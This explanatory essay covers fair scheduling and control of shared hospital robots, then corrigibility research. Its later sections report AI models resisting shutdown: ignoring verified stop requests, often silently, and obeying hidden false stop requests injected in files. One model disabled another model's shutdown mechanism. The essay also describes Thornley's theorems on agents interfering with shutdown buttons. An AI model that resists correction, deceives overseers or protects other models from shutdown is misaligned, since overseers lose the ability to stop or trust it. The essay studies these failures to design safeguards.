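None of these limits stops a user from monopolising a robot by submitting many normal jobs. Suppose one user submits a hundred 10-minute jobs, and a second user then submits one. Under first-come-first-served, the second user waits up to 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours. If users take turns, the second user's job runs as soon as the current one ends, so the wait is at most 10 minutes. The first user's last job finishes only 10 minutes later than it would under first-come-first-served.

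The wait still grows with the number of users, but no longer with the number of jobs each has submitted. If five others have 10-minute jobs waiting, a newcomer waits up to 50 minutes.

Taking turns has two weaknesses. A user whose jobs last 40 minutes gets four times as much robot time as one whose jobs last 10, unless the queue counts minutes instead of jobs. A user with a hundred accounts also gets a hundred turns. Giving turns to departments instead of accounts prevents this, as long as people can't create departments.

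A blunter method is to set a quota for each user. Slurm can limit how many jobs a user has running, and the total they have running or waiting. It rejects new jobs that would exceed the total. With a total of six, our first user could delay the second by at most an hour. But ten such users could still fill the queue with ten hours of work, and a user who has reached the limit can't submit even an important job. If corrective instructions counted towards the quota, the system could reject a nurse's order for the robot to keep out of a ward because that nurse already had six deliveries waiting.

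Quotas also do little about a flood of jobs that has already begun. Slurm doesn't cancel running jobs when an administrator lowers a limit, but deleting a user's record immediately cancels all of that user's running and waiting jobs. This would be useful against a stolen account, but on a robot each running job should still end in an orderly way.

"Fair share" scheduling is less strict than a quota. According to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, users who have had less than their share move up the queue, and those who have had more can still run jobs when the machine would otherwise be idle. Past use counts for less over time, halving every 7 days by default. But according to *Run time decay*, a guide to LSF from the Technical University of Denmark, a user who runs only short jobs may always outrank a user with one long job, because finished jobs count for less over time while the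 long job counts in full until it ends. LSF has a setting that reduces the weight of running jobs at the same rate.

### Time budgets that refill

A time budget gives each user a guaranteed amount of time in every period. The standard method is the constant bandwidth server, where "server" means a reservation of processor time. Luca Abeni and Giorgio Buttazzo introduced it in 1998, in a paper that received TCRTS's *2021 RTSS Influential Paper Award* (2021). The Linux kernel documentation's *Deadline Task Scheduling* describes the version that Linux uses.

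Suppose a hospital pharmacy has a budget of 20 minutes of robot time in every 60. Applied to the robot, the Linux rules would work like this:

1. The pharmacy's first job arrives at 9:00. Its budget is 20 minutes, and its deadline is 10:00.
2. Among the departments that have both work and budget left, the robot serves the one with the earliest deadline.
3. Each minute of service uses up a minute of the budget.
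4. When the budget reaches zero, the pharmacy's other jobs have to wait until 10:00. The budget then refills, and the deadline moves to 11:00.

Once a department has a reserved share, its demands no longer affect anyone else's. Abeni and Buttazzo (2004) call this temporal protection in *Resource Reservation in Dynamic Real-Time Systems*, since a task never exceeds its reserved share, however much it requests.

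Another rule stops the pharmacy from saving up unused time. Suppose it has used only 5 of its 20 minutes by 9:50, when a new job arrives. If it could use the remaining 15 minutes just before its 10:00 deadline and then a fresh 20, it could hold the robot for much longer than its share allows. Linux divides the remaining budget by the minutes left until the deadline (15/10) and compares the result with the normal rate (20/60). Because the result is higher, the pharmacy loses the old 15 minutes and gets a new budget of 20 minutes with a deadline of 10:50. If the job had arrived at 9:10, the result would have been 15/50, which is below 20/60, and the pharmacy would have kept its old budget and deadline.

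A robot will often exceed a department's time budget because it can't leave a job the moment the budget runs out. The refill rule accounts for this by adding the new budget to whatever remains, even if that amount is negative. If the robot goes 6 minutes over to finish disinfecting a room, the department gets 14 minutes in the next period instead of 20.

The guarantee applies to each period, so service can still be uneven. The pharmacy might get its 20 minutes at the start of one hour and at the end of the next, leaving a gap of 80 minutes. In *Real-Time Analysis of Servers for General Job Arrivals*, Kumar, Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a reservation of 1 unit of time in every 5 goes 8 units without service.

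A strict budget can also leave the robot idle while jobs are waiting. If the pharmacy submits the hundred 10-minute jobs, the robot runs two an hour and takes about 50 hours to finish them, even if nobody else wants to use it. Two variants of the budget avoid this problem.

In the original "soft" version, an empty budget refills at once, but the deadline is postponed by a full period. The pharmacy can then keep using an idle robot. If it does so from 9:00 to 12:00, it uses up nine budgets and its deadline moves to 19:00. If two other departments with the same allowance then keep the robot fully busy, their deadlines come first, and the pharmacy waits about 4 hours. This may be fair over the whole day, but the pharmacy is now worse off than if it had left the robot idle all morning. Kumar and colleagues show that work can wait arbitrarily long in this way.

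Linux's optional "reclaiming" makes a task's budget last longer when other tasks don't use all of theirs. In the kernel's example, two tasks each have 4 units of time in every 8. One stops after 2 units, but the system can't safely give its unused share to the other until unit 4. After that, the other task uses its budget at half the normal rate, so it runs for 6 units on a budget of 4. This seems the better variant for a shared robot, because a department can use idle time without losing any of its own time later.

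### Admission control

Budgets work only if the robot has enough processor time to meet them all. Admission control checks this before accepting a new task. Linux adds up each task's budget divided by its period and refuses any task that would push the total over a limit, which is 95% by default. This leaves at least 5% of processor time for everything else.

Suppose three departments have reserved 20, 15 and 12 minutes of each hour on one robot. At a limit of 95%, departments can reserve 57 minutes in total. A fourth department's request for 15 minutes would bring the total to 62, so the fleet manager should refuse it and offer up to 10 minutes. Linux administrators can switch the check off, but tasks then have no guarantee of getting their time, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

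In a fleet, a job can miss its deadline even when the jobs' shares add up to less than the fleet's capacity. Suppose each of six robots takes the waiting job with the earliest deadline. Six 1-minute deliveries arrive, due in 59 minutes, together with one 60-minute job due in 60 minutes. All six robots start with a delivery, so the long job starts a minute late and misses its deadline, although the work fills only 66 of the fleet's 360 robot-minutes. This is a version of Dhall's effect, which the kernel documentation describes for processors.

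The documentation also gives a safer test for *M* processors:

total share ≤ *M* − (*M* − 1) × largest single share

If no job needs more than half of its period, six robots can safely accept 6 − 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 robots' worth of work. If a single job needs its whole period, as in the example, they can accept only one robot's worth. The formula assumes that any robot can do any job and leave it at any moment, so a real fleet needs a larger margin.

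According to OSRF, an Open-RMF fleet bids only for jobs it can process. This simple admission check mainly tests what the robots can do. A hospital would also need to check how much time the job's sender has already reserved.

If a job is refused, someone may have to carry the medicine by hand. But a refusal at 9:00 gives staff time to do that, whereas if the job is accepted and never runs, staff may not notice until the afternoon.

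### Ageing

The usual way to prevent starvation is ageing, which raises a job's priority as it waits. If priority rises by 0.1 a minute, a routine job that starts at priority 1 matches a new urgent job at priority 10 after (10 − 1) / 0.1 = 90 minutes. In LSF, an administrator would set this as an increase of 1 every 10 minutes. The example in DTU's *Configure job priority escalation* is an increase of 3 every 20 minutes, which would reduce the wait to 60 minutes.

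Urgent jobs age too, so a routine job goes ahead of an urgent one only if the urgent one arrived more than 90 minutes later. This is equivalent to first-come-first-served with a 90-minute head start for urgent jobs, so newer urgent jobs can't keep a routine job waiting forever.

But ageing adds no capacity. When a robot has more work than it has time for, only routine jobs fall behind under strict priority, but under ageing urgent jobs eventually fall behind too. A hospital that uses ageing therefore also needs admission control to keep an overload from delaying urgent jobs.

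Submitting many jobs at once makes this worse. If a user submits a hundred 10-minute routine jobs at 9:00, the robot will have finished nine of them by 10:30. The other 91 then reach priority 10 together and compete with new urgent jobs. Slurm can limit how many of a user's waiting jobs gain priority from age. With a limit of two, at most two of the jobs would have reached priority 10.

A job that gains priority while it waits can lose that priority when it is interrupted. According to DTU's *Automatic job priority escalation*, LSF resets the priority a job has gained if the job goes back into the queue to run again. If a fleet manager did this whenever a robot left a disinfection round for an urgent delivery, the round would return to priority 1 each time and might never finish. A job should keep the priority it gained by waiting unless the job itself caused the interruption.

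Ageing creates a new danger, because a routine job that has waited long enough can outrank a corrective instruction. A routine delivery that has waited 2 hours has priority 13. If staff then send a priority-10 instruction to keep out of a ward, it waits behind the delivery, which may be going to that ward. Raising the correction to priority 20 only postpones the problem, since a routine job reaches 20 after 190 minutes. LSF lets jobs age past the highest priority that users can assign.

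One remedy is to cap ageing so that routine jobs never reach the priority of urgent ones, but then routine jobs can starve again. Ranking corrections separately works better. As DTU explains, LSF compares queue priorities before job priorities, so a job in a higher queue goes ahead of every job in a lower one regardless of age. Slurm similarly considers jobs that can preempt others before it compares ordinary priorities. In the hospital, a separate queue for corrections would come first, and ageing would apply only to the jobs below it.

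An LSF customer reports a similar conflict in *Limit Priority Over Time and Max User Priority by Queue* (2025), a request to IBM. The customer says ageing breaks workflows that use priority to put jobs in order, and asks for a setting that can differ by queue. IBM lists the request for future consideration.

### Spot's lease

All these limits assume that the fleet manager can take the robot away from a job. But the program running the job may keep sending commands. On Spot, only the program that holds the lease can command the robot, and Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes how programs get, keep and lose it:

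1. A program acquires the lease when nobody else has it. Other programs can still read Spot's camera images and status, but the robot rejects their commands.
2. The owner keeps sending "keep-alive" signals.
3. If the signals stop for too long, the lease becomes "stale", and another program may acquire it. If the old owner reconnects before that happens, the lease becomes "fresh" again.
4. When the owner has finished, it returns the lease so that others don't have to wait for it to become stale.

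The robot also stops working if the owner stops communicating. According to Boston Dynamics' *Understanding Spot Programming*, Spot sits down if it can and then powers off.

The owner can delegate control by issuing numbered sub-leases. If a disinfection program holds lease 5, it might give the navigation software sub-lease [5, 1], and the navigation software might give the movement software [5, 1, 1]. Spot compares the numbers from left to right, and the lease with the higher number at the first difference takes priority. So [5, 2] beats [5, 1], and [6, 1] beats [5, 13]. A command that arrives late from an earlier step therefore can't override one from a newer step.

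The lease deals well with a program that crashes or loses its connection, but not with one that is running normally and doing the wrong thing. In Boston Dynamics' Python software, a separate object sends the keep-alive signals in the background, and these show only that the lease's owner is connected, not that its job is making progress. If the disinfection program is stuck in a "Retry" step and keeps sending Spot to the same locked door, the signals continue, so the lease never becomes stale and no other program can acquire it in the ordinary way.

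A program could stop renewing its lease when a progress timeout expires. Boston Dynamics gives programmers similar advice for Spot's software stop, which is to send check-ins only while the user interface is still responding, so that a frozen program doesn't keep the motors powered. If the program just stopped renewing its lease, though, Spot might sit down and switch off in a doorway, so it would be better to send the robot somewhere safe and return the lease.

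If a program doesn't release its lease, a supervisor can take control by force with the TakeLease command. If the supervisor uses it on a tablet, the tablet gets lease 6. When the disinfection program next sends Spot to the locked door with a sub-lease of 5, the robot rejects the command. The old program doesn't have to do anything for this to work, not even read a message. The takeover also solves the earlier problem in which a program still working through its rooms replaced a correction with a drive to the next room.

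The takeover transfers control but doesn't choose a safe place for the robot, so the supervisor still has to send a command. It also doesn't end the old program. If the supervisor returns the lease while that program is still running, the program may acquire it again and send the robot back to the door.

Boston Dynamics advises programmers to leave the takeover to a person who knows what they are taking control from, because anyone else might interrupt Spot on a staircase or while its arm is holding something. But software can ignore this advice. DroneDeploy, whose software can control Spot, documents an "acquire" function that takes the lease by force if another program has it. UW Robot Learning (2021), a university lab, also takes the lease by force in its start-up instructions, and compares this to the "hijack" option on the operator's screen. If every program starts with a forced takeover,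 the lease no longer protects anyone's work, and a supervisor's correction lasts only until the next program starts.

### A combined design for the hospital robot

Suppose one robot serves the cleaning department, the pharmacy and the kitchen, which have budgets of 40, 10 and 4 minutes an hour. That adds up to 54 minutes, or 90% of the robot's time, and leaves 6 minutes for emergencies and delays. The fleet manager could choose the next job like this:

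1. Corrective instructions come first. They have their own queue and don't count towards any quota or budget.
2. Emergency deliveries come next. A department can send one even if it has used up its budget, but the time comes off its next budget.
3. For other work, departments with budget left take turns. If none of them has both work and budget left, any department with work may use the robot.
4. Within a department, the job with the highest priority runs first, and waiting jobs gain 1 every 10 minutes.

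Budgets already keep one department from starving another of robot time. Ageing, which raises a job's priority the longer it waits, is still useful within a department, where a stream of urgent pharmacy deliveries could otherwise hold up a routine one forever.

| What goes wrong | Limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A job is very long or never ends | Refuse jobs over 60 minutes unless a supervisor approves, and end a running job in an orderly way when its time is up | Throughput: staff have to split long rounds, which adds driving |
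| The robot stops making progress | Alert staff after 60 seconds without movement on a drive, 10 minutes without a finished room, or three failed attempts | Throughput: some false alarms |
| One department floods the queue | Turns and budgets | Throughput: the department's own work takes longer |
| The departments need more time than the robot has | Reserve at most 90% of its time | Throughput: people have to carry some deliveries by hand |
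| A routine job keeps losing to newer ones | Ageing, for at most two jobs per department | Safety: a new urgent delivery may wait behind an old routine one |
| A correction waits behind old jobs or exceeds a quota | A separate queue with no quota, open only to certain staff | Throughput: a mistaken correction stops useful work |
| A program keeps control while doing the wrong thing | A lease that a supervisor can take by force | Safety: the robot may be in a doorway or carrying a load |

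If the pharmacy submits a hundred 10-minute deliveries, it gets about one an hour while the other departments are busy, and more when they aren't. A kitchen job that arrives just as a disinfection round begins waits up to 40 minutes, because routine jobs don't interrupt each other in this design. The robot could instead switch to waiting jobs between rooms, but if each detour added 4 minutes of driving, three detours an hour would take 12 minutes, a fifth of the robot's time. It seems better to let only emergencies and corrections interrupt a round.

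A correction then waits no longer than the gap between interruption points, unless another correction is ahead of it or the robot is stuck. To keep ordinary deliveries out of the corrections queue, the fleet manager could accept only a few kinds of instruction there, such as "stop this job", "leave this area" and "keep out of this ward".

The forced takeover should be the last resort before the emergency stop. Before the takeover, the supervisor's screen should show what the robot is doing, what it is carrying and which program holds the lease. After the takeover, the supervisor moves the robot to a safe place and cancels the old job in the fleet manager. The supervisor should return the lease only when the old program has stopped.

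## Should a later instruction always override an earlier one?

A supervisor can forcibly take control of a robot from a program, but staff still need to know which of two conflicting instructions the robot should follow when both came from people entitled to give them. A correction only works if it overrides the earlier instruction, which is a reason to follow the newer one. But the newer one may be careless, come from someone junior, or be an order to ignore all later corrections.

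### Apples on Monday, oranges on Tuesday

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it is open to correction. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

An open question in this research is why newer instructions should override older ones. Suppose you tell an agent on Monday to buy apples every week, and on Tuesday you tell it to buy oranges instead. It should clearly buy oranges. If you say nothing on Wednesday, it should still follow Tuesday's instruction, so it can't ignore the past. Every instruction is slightly old by the time the agent has heard it, so an agent that obeyed only instructions given at that exact moment would do nothing.

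The agent shouldn't decide for itself whether you still want what you asked for. If it acts on its own estimate of your wishes, it may become confident enough in that estimate to disregard what you tell it.

Suppose that on Monday you tell an agent to buy apples, and on Tuesday you give it a conflicting order to buy oranges. Tuesday's order might take priority because you usually know more by then. But people also forget things, and the same reasoning would let the agent refuse today's order because tomorrow's will be better informed. A better explanation is that you can take Monday's order into account when you give Tuesday's, but not the other way around. This is still incomplete, because the agent should buy oranges even if you have forgotten about the apples.

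The law has a similar principle, *lex posterior derogat priori*, under which a later law repeals an earlier one that conflicts with it. One justification is that lawmakers presumably know about the earlier law and mean to overrule it. This doesn't explain why lawmakers can't protect a law by including a clause that forbids later laws from repealing it.

The need for correction supports a more limited rule. If the later of two contradictory instructions never wins, nobody can correct the agent. The later one therefore has to win eventually, though not necessarily at once. Five possible rules compare as follows:

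| Rule | What the agent buys | Can you correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first: each order outranks all earlier ones | Oranges from Tuesday | Yes |
| Past-favouring: orders from a certain time ago, such as one day, rank highest | Apples until Wednesday, then oranges | Yes, unless it looks too far back |
| Delayed: newest first, but each order takes effect after a delay, such as one day | Apples until Wednesday, then oranges | Yes, unless the delay is too long |
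| Time-neutral: all orders count equally, like votes | A tie on Tuesday | Hardly. After 364 orders for apples, you need 365 for oranges |
| Reverse: each order outranks all later ones | Apples forever | No |

This leaves open how long a delay is too long. The length hardly matters in the fruit example, but the hospital example suggests that, in practice, a correction has to take effect before the mistake it is meant to prevent. The off-limits ward was 15 minutes away, so a 2-minute delay was harmless but a 35-minute delay was too long.

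In a first-come-first-served queue, a later instruction takes effect only after a delay that depends on how much work other people have submitted, so staff can't tell in advance whether they will be able to correct the robot in time. If the robot never interrupts a job and its current job never ends, the earlier instruction in effect always overrides later ones.

### Rank and recency

Giving priority to the newest instruction is a good default for a robot with one user. With several users, the job system also has to account for who gave each instruction. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege as its level of authority, which depends on how much the system or its designer trusts the source. When two instructions conflict, the one with higher privilege takes precedence. Language models need this ranking so that, for example, text returned by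 a tool can't override the user's request.

In the hospital, the nurse in charge ranks above pharmacists, who rank above cleaners. The table compares a newest-first rule with one that goes by rank and uses recency only to break ties.

| Instructions, in order | Newest first | Rank first, then newest |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse in charge bans the robot from a ward. A cleaner then orders it to disinfect that ward. | Enters the ward | Stays out |
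| The nurse in charge bans the robot from a ward. The same nurse then orders it to disinfect every room on the floor. | Enters the ward | Enters the ward |
| The nurse in charge orders a delivery. A cleaner then sees a child in the robot's path and tells it to stop. | Stops | Keeps going |
| A pharmacist orders a delivery and adds that nobody may cancel it. The nurse in charge then cancels it. | Stops | Stops |

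In the first case, ranking is clearly better. A system like TypeGo, where any user's new instruction replaces the old job, would let the cleaner undo the ban without knowing it existed.

Neither rule handles the second case well. The nurse has probably forgotten the ban, or wasn't thinking of it when asking for "every room". The legal principle rests on the assumption that whoever made the later rule knew about the earlier one and meant to overrule it, which is implausible here. A standing ban should therefore end only when someone explicitly lifts it. The robot could disinfect the rest of the floor and ask about the ward. Forgotten bans would pile up under this rule, so each ban needs an owner and a review date, when the system asks the owner whether to keep it.

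In the third case, ranking is dangerous. The cleaner could press the emergency stop, but may be too far away to reach it. It seems best to let anyone hold the robot where it is, whatever their rank, but to allow a restart only by someone who ranks at least as high as the person who ordered the job.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives a formal version of the ranking rule, in which an instruction is active unless it conflicts with one of higher privilege. Under this rule, two conflicting instructions of equal rank both stay active, so a job queue also needs recency or something else to choose between them.

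The other addition concerns instructions that no longer apply. Suppose a cleaner asks the robot to tidy a storeroom, a pharmacist bans robots from the storeroom, and the nurse in charge then reopens it to them. The nurse's instruction deactivates the ban. But taken literally, the formal rule also deactivates the cleaner's job, because it still conflicts with the pharmacist's higher-ranked ban. The system should instead check instructions from the highest rank down and let only active ones override others.

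Recency can also be a poor tiebreaker between people of equal rank. Two nurses, for example, could keep sending a robot back and forth. If that happens, the robot should wait somewhere safe while the system alerts someone who outranks both. Or suppose a team of five is deciding where to send the robot, and four say ward A before the last says ward B. If the robot treats each answer as a new order, it goes to B, but it would have gone to A if they had spoken in reverse order. The system needs a way to detect when several instructions form a single decision.

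Tests of language models don't yet cover much of this. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) measures how well models resolve conflicts between instructions of different rank, but mostly in short, bounded exchanges. It notes that a test of longer workflows would first have to specify how people can update authorised instructions and what compliance means as the situation changes.

### An order not to accept a cancel

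If the newest instruction always overrides earlier ones, nobody can make a job uncancellable, because a later cancel overrides any order to ignore cancels. But this depends on what the software checks first. If it starts by discarding messages that a current order tells it to ignore, it never compares the cancel with that order, and the older order stays in force.

It is unsettled whether a corrigible agent should ever obey an order to ignore later instructions. There can be good reasons to give one. A pharmacist who sends a drug to a patient in cardiac arrest may worry that someone will cancel the delivery by mistake. But the pharmacist can't foresee everything that might happen on the way, such as a fire in the corridor, and the order prevents other people from redirecting the robot in response.

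A narrower order can give the pharmacist most of this protection. Until 10:30, it could allow only the pharmacist or someone of higher rank to cancel the delivery, and require them to confirm the cancellation. This guards against a junior colleague's mistake but leaves a way to correct the robot. More generally, an instruction could restrict people at or below the sender's rank, but never people above it. It should always expire and never disable the emergency stop or the right to hold the robot in place.

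The pharmacist may also cancel the delivery personally at 10:10. The robot should then stop before asking for confirmation. If the cancellation was a mistake, the patient waits a few seconds longer, whereas driving on until someone confirmed would delay a genuine correction.

### When finishing the job is a reason to prevent a correction

The discussion so far has assumed that the robot has no stake in which instruction it follows. But an agent that plans ahead to achieve a goal may have a reason to prevent the next instruction from arriving, because it can't finish its job if someone stops it.

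Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about this. They concern an agent that knows it has a shutdown button and can interfere with it. To say that the agent "prefers" one outcome to another means only that it acts as if it did, so the theorems don't require it to have feelings. They rest on these premises:

| Premise | In plain words | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
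| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and takes this into account now | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It doesn't care if probability moves between prospects it is indifferent between | 1 |
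| Better Chances | It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B | 1 |
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between two courses of events if it achieves the same at each step and shuts down at the same time | 3 |
| Patience | It will sometimes give up a smaller gain now for a larger one later | 3 |

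The first theorem shows that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it, while an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. Suppose staff have a 50% chance of stopping a robot if it leaves the button alone, and a 10% chance if it blocks the way to the button. A robot that prefers to finish its round will block the way, because doing so raises its chance of carrying on from 50% to 90%. The theorem assumes that the robot loses nothing by interfering.

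An agent that didn't care about the button would avoid this problem, but the second theorem shows that such indifference is hard to combine with usefulness. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts, whether it shuts down early or late. It prefers more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. If it is indifferent between finding 3 facts with an early shutdown and 2 with a late one, it must prefer 3 facts with a late shutdown to 3 with an early one. Each early outcome can tie with at most one late outcome, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference about when it shuts down, and so may have a reason to interfere.

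The third theorem is that a patient agent will give up present gains to interfere with a shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts in the second hour than 50 in the first, and gains nothing from an hour in which it finds no facts. It will then spend the first hour preventing a shutdown instead of finding 50 facts, if this lets it find 101 in the second. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. This is a difficult tradeoff, because an agent that never gives up anything now for a later gain is of little use.

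Thornley doubts that the obvious remedy, training the agent to dislike tampering with the button, would be reliable. An agent that learns not to block the button might still hide what it is doing, mislead the people who could press the button, or find another method that nobody trained it to avoid. Its dislike of tampering could also be too weak to stop it when it has a lot to gain.

The theorems don't show that any existing robot behaves this way. An ordinary fleet manager has no model of being stopped, and a language model's choices may be too inconsistent to meet the premises. The theorems are mainly useful for identifying what designers could change, since an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one premise.

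Thornley, in an essay also titled *The Shutdown Problem*, proposes to drop Completeness. The agent would have no preference between two outcomes in which it shuts down at different times, even if one improved a little. Someone undecided between careers as an accountant and a clown might similarly stay undecided after one offered a dollar more. Such an agent wouldn't give up anything to change when it shuts down, so a small penalty would be enough to deter it from interfering. To train it, developers would lower its reward for repeatedly choosing outcomes with the same shutdown time, which encourages it to choose between shutdown times at random.

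Most corrective instructions change a job instead of shutting down the robot. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats the two as closely related, since giving an agent a new goal is much like replacing it with a different agent. The paper proposes giving the agent a new goal of doing whatever would be good under the original goal, except that it accepts updates. A disinfection robot with such a goal would still clean efficiently, but would gain nothing by refusing an instruction to skip a ward.

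### Would a perfectly obedient robot block new instructions?

Researchers disagree about whether a robot whose only goal is to follow instructions would be safe from this problem. Some argue that if the robot's goal covers only the instructions it already has, the surest way to carry them out is to prevent anyone from issuing new ones. Others reply that a sensible assistant wouldn't take "fetch me a coffee" as a reason to stop its user from interrupting. The first group answers that a system may understand common sense without being guided by it, especially once it can reason in more depth than its developers tested.

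One response is to make following future instructions part of the system's goal. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* argues that an AI that could match people across most tasks should aim to follow the instructions people have given it, would give it now, and will give it later. It then wouldn't cut off communication to finish its current job. But the essay acknowledges that this goal conflicts with shutting down on command, since a system that is switched off can't follow later instructions. The system might also seek power so that it could carry out future orders more fully.

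The robot therefore needs to preserve people's ability to instruct it, without trying to maximise the number of instructions it carries out. Carey and Everitt define something close to this, which they call shutdown instructability. It has three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if a person asks the agent to shut down, it does so with certainty, along with any other agents it has set to work.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect stopping to be better than continuing. The agent has to ensure this, so it can't hide what it is doing.
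- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave people worse off than some neutral baseline.

A hospital robot fails the vigilance condition if it reports that it is in the corridor when it is entering the ward, even if it would stop on request. A robot that carries every patient's only supply of a drug may fail the caution condition, because stopping it would harm someone and even an attentive nurse would hesitate to do so.

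Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions does no harm on average. Obedience and vigilance ensure that it stops whenever stopping is the better choice. It therefore does at least as well as an agent that always stops, and caution ensures that always stopping is at least neutral.

Carey and Everitt also consider an agent that stops whenever it should, but not necessarily because anyone asked. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what the user asks, yet still serves the user's actual values. It works well until the user simply wants to be obeyed. They show that an agent must be obedient and ensure vigilance to remain at least as good as a shutdown when people's values and behaviour change, provided those people stay vigilant. This is a good argument for following the current instruction even if the robot seems to know what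 you want, because you may have changed your mind.

The definition covers one person and one request to stop, so it doesn't help when two nurses disagree. It also doesn't limit how long a shutdown may take.

It is also hard to build an agent that fits the definition. One older method fully compensates the agent for being shut down, but the agent may then neglect its shutdown mechanism or create helpers that don't stop. Another has the agent learn people's values, but the agent may ignore an instruction if its initial assumptions about those values are wrong. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm guarantees all three conditions, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowledge of what people really value, and an agent with that knowledge would hardly need instructions. Hospitals can still approximate the conditions with accurate status reports, frequent interruption points and backup supplies.

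### Do current models stop when told to?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models by inserting a request to stop into records of unfinished software tasks. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid a false stop request in a file or database result that the model read, where the model should have kept working. The table shows results for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

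| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

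When they had no way to check who was asking, most models either ignored many genuine requests or obeyed many false ones. This is a reason for hospitals to authenticate corrections before they reach the model. As with cancellations, though, ignoring a genuine request is usually worse than obeying a false one.

Some models checked the signature, confirmed that the request was genuine, and carried on anyway, often because the task came first or was nearly finished. Others treated a low-budget warning and an order to stop as a reason to work faster. In the runs without a signature check, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning that the model continued without refusing or asking for more time. An operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most of the failures in those runs.

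People disagree about why some AI models resist shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier Palisade Research test in which models had done so. The researchers concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, not to preserve itself. When they stated in the prompt that complying with a shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped. Critics reply that the original instructions were already fairly clear, and that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what the self-preservation theory predicts.

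Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a similar dispute. Google DeepMind researchers found that scheming to avoid shutdown almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal, and that businesses rarely use such wording. Song, whose team had studied whether models protect other models from shutdown, replied that the team's prompts contained no such language. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model after the two had interacted well.

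The remedy depends on why a robot ignores a correction, even though it enters the hospital ward whether it is trying to preserve itself or finish its round. If the cause is unclear priorities, developers can fix much of the problem by stating that a correction outranks the current job. Biyani and colleagues' results suggest that identifying the sender isn't enough, since a valid signature shows who sent a request but not whether it outranks that job.

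These tests have limits. Biyani and colleagues replayed recorded work and blocked any further commands, so they measured what the models tried to do next, not whether a running system shut down. They also didn't test whether a model would prevent someone from sending the request, which is the behaviour that Thornley's theorems concern. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, and when other models judged the transcripts, they rated most of those from the benchmark as very likely to be evaluations.

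None of the models was controlling a robot, but a robot whose planner is a language model could fail in the same ways. Even a 1% failure rate is too high for an instruction that protects people, which is another reason to have separate software enforce corrections.
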